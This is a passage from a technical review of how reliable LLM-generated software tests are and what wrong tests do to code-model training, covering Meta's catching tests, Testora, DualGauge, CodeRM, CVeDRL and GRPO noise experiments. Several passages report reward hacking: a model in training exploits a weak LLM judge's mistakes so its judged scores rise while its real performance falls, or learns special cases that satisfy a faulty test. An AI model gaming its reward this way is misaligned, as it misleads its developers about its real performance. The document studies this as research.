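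All four tests pass on the old version and fail on the new one, so the results alone can't distinguish them. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) treats the same results as evidence against the test. The researchers changed what programs do, had models write tests for the changed versions, and examined the tests that failed. If a test also failed on the original program, they concluded that the test was badly made. If it passed on the original and ran the changed lines, they concluded that it still matched the old behaviour. At Meta, a test with the same record may have found a bug. Which explanation is right depends on whether someone wanted the new behaviour.

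Meta's system finds only damage to things that worked before, because a test of a newly added function can't pass on the old version, where the function doesn't exist.

### Generating the catches

Writing many tests for every change would be expensive. The system therefore runs overnight on spare computers and covers only those of the previous day's changes that a risk model has flagged. It generates tests in two ways:

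- The "dodgy diff" method (a diff is a proposed change) treats the new version as a deliberately broken copy of the old one and asks a model for tests that tell them apart.
- The intent-aware method has a model infer what the change is for and how an attempt at it could go wrong. It inserts each of these possible bugs into a copy of the old version, then writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the broken copy. Finally, it runs the tests on the actual change and keeps those that fail.

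Becker and colleagues compared these methods with tests written without any knowledge of the change.

| How the tests arose | Tests | Weak catches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-aware method | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |
| Dodgy diff method | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Hardening tests written for the old version | 6,693 | 109 | 1.6% |
| Tests that failed on the new version by accident | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
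| All | 22,126 | 231 | 1.0% |

The row of accidental failures shows how much it helps to run tests on the old version. Another Meta system was designed to write passing tests, but 13,001 of its tests failed on the new version. Only 29 of these passed on the old one. Most of the others were presumably broken, though some may have tested new functions or exposed old bugs.

### What the assessors read

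Three automatic assessors score each weak catch from −1 (very likely a false alarm) to 1 (very likely a bug). Two of the scores come from language models, which receive the test's code, the record of the failed run, the change to the program, and the inferred intention behind that change.

In the `count_between` example, the record shows that the function returned 4 instead of 5, and the code change shows that someone deleted a `+ 1`. To tell whether the deletion was deliberate, we need to know what the change was intended to do. In the first version of the system, a model inferred this from the code and the change's title and summary. If the summary is vague, the model may have to rely on the code and could then mistake a bug for the purpose of the change.

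For one of the two scores, the system prompts Llama 3.3 70B to answer yes or no to whether the failure is unexpected. It calculates the score from the probability of the answer's first token, so a confident yes scores close to 1 and a confident no close to −1.

The other score comes from an ensemble that includes Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model rates the likelihood of an unexpected bug as high (1), medium (0) or low (−1), and the system takes the median. If three models answer high, low and low, the score is −1. Becker and colleagues chose the median over the mean because the ratings have an order but no exact distances between them. The median also prevents one outlying rating from deciding the result. Each model adds a short explanation for the human reviewers.

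The third assessor uses fixed rules. Engineers examined 600 weak catches by hand in October and November 2025 and turned the patterns they noticed into checks on the code change, the test and the execution record. The table lists some of these checks.

| Pattern | Suggests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test sets up a mock (a stand-in for another part of the system) incorrectly | False alarm | The stand-in caused the failure |
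| The test requires a function to run a certain number of times | False alarm | A correct program may work differently inside |
| The new code raises a "not implemented" exception | False alarm | The engineer has probably added an outline to fill in later |
| A value flips between true and false | Bug | Suspicious unless the change gives a reason for it |
| Any behaviour differs after a refactoring | Bug | Refactoring reorganizes code and should not alter what it does |
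| A value becomes null, though the expression that defines it is the same | Bug | The change probably had a side effect |

Suppose a refactoring changes the result of a permission check from true to false. Two of these patterns then suggest a bug, but if the test also has a broken mock, the mock may have caused the change. In the system, a false-alarm pattern essentially eliminates the catch, while a bug pattern only adds weight to it.

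### Why 98% precision means little

When the language models assessed the 600 weak catches, over 98% of those they marked as false alarms were false alarms. Becker and colleagues warn against reading much into this precision, because almost every weak catch is a false alarm. If 12 of the 600 were real bugs, an assessor that called everything a false alarm would be right 98% of the time and miss all 12.

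The team considers the reduction in human work more important. Discarding the catches with the lowest scores cut the number that people had to review by about 70%, and the team believes that this lost no real bugs. The 98% figure can't confirm that. Seventy percent of the 600 catches is 420, and if 2% of those were real bugs, about eight would have been discarded. Checking the team's belief would require the share of real bugs that the assessors discard, which the paper doesn't report.

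Other evidence on whether the scores mean anything is mixed. Across 531 catches, the rule-based assessor agreed with the language models about false alarms slightly less often than chance would predict, and the two language-model scores agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Becker and colleagues argue that the assessors pick up different signals, but noise would also produce low agreement.

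To distinguish these explanations, they compared catches on changes that reviewers had accepted with catches on changes that engineers had abandoned or reverted, or that needed more work. All three assessors reported bugs significantly more often in the second group for tests from the dodgy diff method, which is hard to explain as noise. None of them did so for tests from the intent-aware method, although the ensemble found significantly more false alarms among accepted changes. The support is therefore weakest for the method that produces the most catches. The comparison is also rough, since engineers abandon changes for many reasons besides bugs.

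### Asking about the behaviour before showing the test

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about catches that looked promising. Eight of the catches were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Of the other four, two led engineers to add protective code, and two led them to abandon the change.

The 19.5% success rate is uncertain because the sample is small; the data are compatible with rates from about 10% to 34%. People also chose which engineers to contact while they were still developing the rules, so the rate doesn't measure the assessors' accuracy.

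The messages began by describing what had changed, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false. They then asked whether the engineer expected this. An engineer who has just written the change can usually answer in seconds or minutes. Working out why an unfamiliar test fails takes much longer, and the effort is wasted if the test is wrong. The engineer therefore looks at the test only if the new behaviour is unexpected.

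When a question is quick to answer, a false alarm wastes little time, so the system can raise more doubtful cases and miss fewer bugs. The rule-based assessor therefore gives a higher score to patterns that are easy to dismiss. A flipped true-or-false value is quick to check, for example, whereas a new order of items in a large data structure may take far longer. A judge that used these rules to accept or reject programs would have to remove this adjustment, because how easy a question is to answer has nothing to do with whether the code is wrong.

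Harman and colleagues had suggested a cautious target of 80% precision, or one false alarm for every four real bugs. The trial had roughly the reverse ratio, with 33 false alarms and eight real bugs. Meta (2026) states in its announcement of the system that these tests need human review only when they catch a bug, but most of the engineers in the trial had to answer a question about a change that was fine. This was tolerable because each answer took at most a few minutes. A judge that rejected every change flagged in the trial would have rejected about four good changes for each bad one.

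The procedure also makes the engineer the final authority. Harman and colleagues adopt this as a practical convention, since someone has to decide what the program should do. But an engineer who has misunderstood the task may expect the wrong behaviour and dismiss a real bug.

### Taking the intention from the text of a change

If there is nobody to ask, a judge can look for the developers' intention in what they wrote. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) tests this with a system called Testora, which runs model-written tests on Python libraries before and after a change. If the outputs differ, Testora shows a model the difference along with the change's title, description, commit messages and discussion.

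In one case, a function that calculates entropy returned 2.3588 before a code change and 2.5285 after it. The description of the change mentioned only support for more array types, which shouldn't affect the result. Testora correctly classified the difference as unintended.

Simply asking whether a difference was intended gave poor answers, partly because the model overlooked tests that misused the library. Testora therefore asks five questions, and reports a difference only if the model concludes that it

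- is more than a change of wording or format,
- doesn't come from randomness,
- involves only public functions,
- comes from a valid input, and
- doesn't match what the developer wanted.

Pradel checked the classifier on 164 differences that he had labeled by hand, 139 intended and 25 unintended. Its precision was 58% and its recall was 60%, so it found about 15 of the 25 unintended differences and wrongly flagged about 11 intended ones. About 87% of its answers were correct, compared with 85% for answering "intended" every time.

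Even an unintended difference can be a bug fix. Across the whole study, Testora found 30 changes with unintended effects, and 11 of them fixed a bug by accident. For example, a change meant to make a pandas function faster also stopped it from crashing on missing values. A judge that rejected every unintended difference would have rejected all 11 of these fixes, which are like the third row of the `count_between` table except that nobody planned them.

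### Ruling out breakdowns: DualGauge

Before asking about intentions, a judge can check that the program ran properly. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this in *DUALGAUGE*, which tests whether model-written programs are both correct and secure. Their system, DualGauge, has 307 tasks described only in words, with no partial code to complete. Some candidates run from the command line and others as a server, so each may need to run in a different way. An agent writes a script to run the candidate and tries it on one test. If this fails, the agent assigns the failure to one of three classes:

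| Class | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A missing software package | Install it and try again |
| Script | The script starts the program incorrectly | Rewrite the script and try again |
| Candidate code | A syntax error | Leave the code alone and record that it can't run |

The agent isn't allowed to repair the candidate, because the system would then be scoring the agent's work. Once the first test runs, the system uses the same environment and script for all the others, and the agent doesn't classify later failures.

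In a manual check of 307 runs, the agent was right 96.3% of the time when it reported usable output, and it recognized 86.3% of the usable outputs. These figures don't measure how well it assigns failures to the three classes. A separate review of 120 failed C++ programs comes closer to measuring that. The program was at fault in 96 cases. Even with automatic repairs, the other 24 failures, one in five, came from missing libraries (22) or the agent (two).

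None of the three classes covers a wrong expected output. DualGauge relies on people to check its tests in advance, but this may not always settle whether the code or the test is wrong. Patir and colleagues examined 15 failures on non-security tests and found that 14 programs had the wrong output format or interface rather than a wrong calculation. Some wrapped the answer in extra JSON, and others ran as a command when the test expected a web service. The researchers attribute this to descriptions that don't fully specify how to call the program. If so, some of these programs may have failed because the tests require more than the task does.

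### Asking a model which side is wrong

The most direct method is to show a model the failing test and ask whether the test or the code is at fault. Zhong and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-4o on 43 failed tests of Fastjson2, a JSON library. They had labeled 22 of the tests as exposing real bugs and 21 as wrong. They gave GPT-4o four solved examples, asked it about each test six times, and took the majority answer. It was right on 31 of the 43, or 72%.

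| How the test failed | Wrong tests recognized | Real bugs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| An assertion failed | 10 of 11 | 10 of 12 |
| The program threw an exception | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The model did little better than guessing on exceptions. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because the library can throw the same exception for an invalid input and for a bug in the library. Adding worked reasoning to the examples didn't help; the model gave 30 correct answers instead of 31.

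The results for assertions look good partly because the sample had about as many real bugs as wrong tests. If only one failed assertion in 20 came from a real bug, the model would, with the same success rates, report about two false alarms for every real bug.

Researchers have since tried to replace the open question with specific criteria. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) adapts tests for known bugs to other functions and reports that models often misclassified the failures when asked directly. Instead, a model first extracts from the original bug report what would count as the same bug. The system records how the program reaches the failure, and the model checks that record against the criteria. This works only if a similar bug is already known.

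A model can also apply general criteria to tests it wrote itself. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that checks general rules on many generated inputs, such as the rule that a sorting function must return an ordered list. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure happens again, whether other code could really supply that input, and whether the program's developers claim it follows the rule. If it decides the failure is a false alarm, it revises the test and runs it again. Otherwise it reports a bug.

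The agent reported 984 likely bugs in 100 Python packages. Its developers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and judged 28 to be real. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) later ran the agent with newer models on databases, compilers and other large programs. The researchers filed 180 bug reports based on its tests. Other people had independently reported 44 of these bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers have confirmed 65, rejected three and not yet responded to 68.

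These counts cover only the failures that the agent or the researchers thought worth reporting. They leave out the failures that the agent blamed on its own tests, and some of those may have been real bugs that went unnoticed because the agent rewrote the test.

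## Scoring and training when some tests stay wrong

Some systems produce far too many test failures to work out what caused each one. One small training experiment described below involves about 600,000 test results per run. Other methods leave individual disputes unsettled and try to make the total score reliable even though some tests are wrong.

### Outvoting wrong tests: CodeRM-8B

*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the simplest rule, which is to pick the candidate that passes the most generated tests. B4's theory shows that this rule can get worse as the number of candidates grows. To counter this, the system generates more tests, up to 100 per problem, and gives harder problems a larger share because they gain more from extra tests.

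The tests come from CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's tests. An automatic filter screened those tests before training, but *CVeDRL*, which trains a competing test-generation model on the same data, reports that many wrong ones got through.

The table shows how well CodeRM-8B's tests separate correct programs from wrong ones.

| | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Right verdicts |
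|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 11.2% | 38.6% | 69.6% |
| 100 tests together | 16.5% | 22.7% | 80.5% |

Using 100 tests removes about two-fifths of the false rejections but adds some false acceptances. The tests are more useful for choosing among candidates. On HumanEval+, they raised the share of problems solved by 18.4 percentage points for Llama3-8B, 5.0 for Llama3-70B and 3.4 for GPT-4o-mini. Tests from Llama3.1-70B, a much larger model, did about as well.

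*CVeDRL* compares the two test writers directly. On HumanEval+, 64.7% of CodeRM-8B's tests ran properly but failed a correct program, compared with 12.8% of CVeDRL's. Yet when each writer supplied 100 tests to choose among Llama3-8B's programs, both led to a correct choice 72.1% of the time, so a ranking can still put a correct program first even when most of the tests are wrong. With only five tests, CVeDRL's were clearly better.

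### How many tests a given error rate requires

*CVeDRL* derives a formula for the number of tests. Let *p* be the probability that a test is correct, and *c* the probability that it reaches the bug in a wrong program. A correct program passes a test with probability *p*. A wrong program fails only if the test is correct and reaches the bug, so it passes with probability 1 − *pc*. The gap between the two is

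$$\Delta = p - (1 - pc) = p(1+c) - 1$$

After *M* independent tests, the probability that a particular wrong program has passed at least as many as a correct one is at most $e^{-M\Delta^2/2}$. With *N* candidates, a share *q* of them correct, there are about (1 − *q*)*N* wrong programs that could win this way. To choose correctly with probability *q*′, it is enough to have

$$M \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{(1-q)\,N}{1-q'}\right)$$

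*CVeDRL* applies this to 100 candidates from GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval+. Of these, 82.6% are correct, and the target is 87.1%. The paper uses 0.96 for *c*, the average share of a program's branches that its tests run.

| Share of tests that are correct | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,600 |
| 60% | 317 |
| 70% | 71 |
| 80% | 30 |
| 85% | 22 |
| 90% | 17 |

*CVeDRL* lists the values for 70%, 80% and 85%, including 21 tests for 85%; the others follow from the formula. Improving the tests from 60% to 70% correct reduces the number needed far more than improving them from 80% to 90%. Below about 51%, the gap is zero or negative, and the formula gives no sufficient number of tests.

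This limit is too strict, since choosing programs with CodeRM-8B's tests worked even though only 33% of the tests passed on correct programs. The formula assumes that a wrong program passes every wrong test ($\theta_0 = 1$ in the notation of the first section), whereas the B4 experiments found $\theta_0$ close to zero on most problems. In a different respect the formula is too optimistic, because it assumes that a correct test exposes a bug whenever it runs the faulty branch, whatever the input.

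The assumption that tests are independent matters more, and CodeRM-8B's error rates suggest that it is often false. If 100 tests were independent and each had CodeRM-8B's single-test error rates, a correct program would pass about 61 of them and a wrong program about 11, so a judge could almost always tell the two apart. But nearly a fifth of the verdicts from 100 tests are wrong. The errors must be concentrated on certain problems or programs, where more tests of the same kind help little.

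CVeDRL's tests may also depend on the program under test. The model sees a program while it writes the test, and training rewarded it for tests that the program passed. The training programs were correct, but a candidate program may contain a bug, which the model could copy into its test.

### Flipping test results during training

Wrong tests can do lasting damage in reinforcement learning, where a model writes programs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the damage by falsifying some test results during training. They trained models on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three tests that its reference solution passes, and evaluated them on 90 other problems with unaltered results.

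Their training method, GRPO, has the model make 16 attempts at a problem and scores each by the share of tests it passes. It then compares each score $r_i$ with the scores of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and attempts with a negative *A* less likely. *A* depends only on score differences within the group, so if all 16 attempts get the same score, every *A* is zero.

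The results for one problem form a pass matrix with 16 rows, one for each attempt, and three columns, one for each test. Plesner and colleagues flipped passes to failures and failures to passes in four patterns, each at a rate of 10%. The table shows the change in each model's best evaluation score, in percentage points. Without flips, the best scores were 90.0% for Qwen3 8B and 90.5% for GLM4 9B.

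| Pattern | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Each result flips separately | −4.6 | −3.0 |
| All of one attempt's results flip together (a row) | −3.6 | −3.9 |
| All attempts' results on one test flip together (a column) | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| The whole matrix flips | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Most of these results come from one or two training runs, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. But for both models, errors that affected every attempt did less harm than errors that affected only some attempts.

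The way GRPO compares attempts may explain this. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, so the model has nothing to learn from comparing them. If the result of one test flips for all of them, each score drops from 1 to 2/3 and every *A* stays at zero. If each result flips independently, about four of the 16 attempts lose at least one test, and training pushes the model away from those correct programs.

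Plesner and colleagues tried rates above 10% only for flips of the whole matrix. Without flips, Qwen3 8B averaged 89.0% over two late evaluations, and its average stayed within one point of that at rates up to 20%. The loss was 2.0 points at 30%, 8.4 at 40% and 53.5 at 50%. At 20%, the data are still compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

Flipping the whole matrix reverses the sign of every *A*. At a flip rate of 30%, training pushes the model in the right direction 70% of the time and in the opposite direction 30% of the time, so on average the model still moves in the right direction, at 40% of the strength. This doesn't show that training would still work if 30% of tests were wrong, because a wrong test affects only one column of the matrix.

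Some of the improvement may also have little to do with tests. An attempt with no properly marked block of code received a fixed penalty, which the researchers never falsified. Early in training, many answers ran out of space before reaching the code, so the model could raise its score just by learning to finish.

### Where flipped results stop resembling wrong tests

Of the four patterns, the flipped column is most like a wrong expected output, because every attempt runs against the same faulty test. The two differ in two important ways, which have opposite effects.

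A flipped test passes every program that should have failed it. A real wrong test usually fails almost every program, and if all 16 attempts fail it, it doesn't affect how they compare. In this respect, a typical wrong test is less harmful than a flipped one.

But Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up. At 48 problems per step, each problem came up about 33 times in the first 260 steps. With a flip rate of 10%, a given test would be wrong about three of those times, whereas a real wrong test is wrong all 33 times. For example, one wrong test of `count_between` expects 0 for the inputs 4 and 4. A program with a special case that returns 0 for those inputs beats a correct program every time the problem comes up, so training keeps reinforcing the special case, while the effects of random flips can cancel out. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their flips don't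 model such lasting errors.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the effect of repeated mistakes. Instead of running the tests, they had a language model judge predict whether each program would pass. The judge's mistakes are not random, so the model in training can learn to exploit them. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the evaluation score peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% early in training, then fell to 65.2% while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The smaller judge recognized more than 90% of the correct results, so its main weakness was accepting wrong ones. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges differ in how often they err as well as in the kinds of mistakes they make, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of repeated mistakes.

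Wrong tests mostly cause false rejections, so it would help to know whether these do less harm than false acceptances. Plesner and colleagues varied the two rates separately, but their design can't show which does more harm. A false rejection changed every result in the group to a failure, and a false acceptance changed every result to a pass. Either way, all properly formatted attempts got the same score, so the model learned nothing about which were better. If both happened at once, every result was reversed.

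These runs do show that losing many comparisons need not do much harm. With false rejections at 50% and false acceptances at 5%, about half of the comparisons were lost, but the score still peaked at 89.6% in the one run at this setting. In this form of training, a VerifierBench checker that rejects every candidate would likewise waste the task without teaching the model to prefer a wrong program. That would be tolerable if the wasted tasks were a random sample, but the model would miss the practice it most needs if they were mostly hard tasks that the checker's author misread.

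Research on mathematics also gives reason for caution. Earlier work found that Qwen models can improve even when trained on incorrect rewards. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute this and argue that noise hurts performance. Plesner and colleagues also used a Qwen model for most of their repeated runs, although their results for GLM4 9B were similar.

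### Partial credit

A reward that requires a program to pass every test gives a correct program nothing if a single test is wrong. RobustTests, the method that uses faulty programs to find good tests, therefore gives some credit for passing part of the suite. Zhang, Yan and colleagues set the rewards as follows:

- 1.1 for passing every test
- −0.1 for passing none
- one-tenth of the share of tests passed for anything in between

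A correct program that passes 39 of 40 tests scores about 0.1, compared with 1.1 for a program that passes all 40. The small score can still help training because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies small differences when no attempt passes every test.

The table shows the resulting values of *A* for eight attempts at a problem with 40 tests, one of them wrong. In the first case, no attempt passes all 40 tests. In the second, one attempt does, because its only bug produces the output that the wrong test expects. The numbers are illustrative.

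| Case | Attempts | Tests passed | *A*, all or nothing | *A*, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching bug | 3 correct | 39 | 0 | +1.3 |
| | 5 wrong | 20 | 0 | −0.8 |
| One matching bug | 1 with the matching bug | 40 | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| | 3 correct | 39 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| | 4 other wrong | 20 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

In the first case, partial credit completely repairs the damage, giving the same values as if the correct programs had earned 1 and the wrong ones 0. In the second case, it has almost no effect, and the wrong test still causes training to favor the program with the bug and discourage the correct ones.

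The same arithmetic may explain why the size of the partial reward hardly mattered in the experiments. Zhang, Yan and colleagues used a factor of 0.10. Performance was stable for factors between 0.05 and 0.20 but fell when they set the factor to zero.

They tested partial credit by training Qwen3-32B on three sets of tests. The table shows the model's scores on LiveCodeBench and a set of Codeforces problems.

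| Training tests | LiveCodeBench, all or nothing | LiveCodeBench, partial credit | Codeforces, all or nothing | Codeforces, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustTests | 67.8% | 68.4% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 65.4% | 66.3% | 35.6% | 37.7% |
| RobustTests without validators | 66.0% | 67.2% | 35.9% | 38.2% |

With the validated RobustTests suites, partial credit added about half a point on LiveCodeBench and nothing on Codeforces. Without the validators, which remove inputs that break a task's rules, it added 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.2 on Codeforces. The gain was larger where more tests were invalid, as expected if partial credit protects against wrong tests. But the differences are small, and the results are reported without margins of error.

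Partial credit only partly made up for leaving bad tests in. On LiveCodeBench, dropping the validators lowered the score by 1.8 points with the all-or-nothing reward and by 1.2 points with partial credit, so partial credit avoided about a third of the loss. The bad tests in this experiment stayed the same throughout training, unlike Plesner and colleagues' flips, so the loss is more direct evidence that lasting errors hurt.

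The loss is smaller than you would expect from the number of invalid tests. Roughly 37% of the raw tests were invalid, including those the validators missed. If even 10% of tests, distributed at random, failed correct programs, almost every suite of 40 would contain such a test, and correct programs would almost never earn the all-or-nothing reward. Yet training with this reward produced a better model with the validated tests than with the CodeContests+ tests. The harmful tests must therefore be concentrated on certain problems, or many correct programs must give the same output as the reference even on invalid inputs.

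*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* found no lasting benefit from rewarding the share of tests passed. Its reward differs from the one in RobustTests, which keeps a large bonus for passing every test. Test quality may also matter, because partial credit has fewer scoring errors to offset when few tests are wrong.

### Training without tests: CodeRM-NT

If wrong tests make poor rewards, a system could stop using tests. *CodeRM-NT* (Xia, Zhang and Sun, 2026) trains a reward model that reads a task and a program and predicts whether the program is correct. (Despite its name, it is not a version of CodeRM-8B, which writes tests.) To create the training data, a language model explores many ways of writing a program, and a model judges the records of how the code ran.

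They report that training with this reward consistently beats training with model-written tests. The detailed results on Hugging Face's *CodeRM-NT* page support this only for averages over six benchmark scores:

| Model in training | Reward from generated tests | Reward from CodeRM-NT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.1% | 62.2% |
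| GLM-4-9B | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.1% | 72.7% |

Of the 30 individual scores, 19 were higher with CodeRM-NT than with generated tests, eight were lower and three were the same. One of the lower scores was Qwen3-4B-Thinking's on the hard part of BigCodeBench, which was 22.3% compared with 25.7%.

These results are only weak evidence that wrong tests harm training. No run used tests known to be correct, so the results can't show how much harm the errors in the generated tests did. CodeRM-NT also makes mistakes, and because it always gives the same program the same score, a model in training could learn to exploit those mistakes as it could a wrong test.
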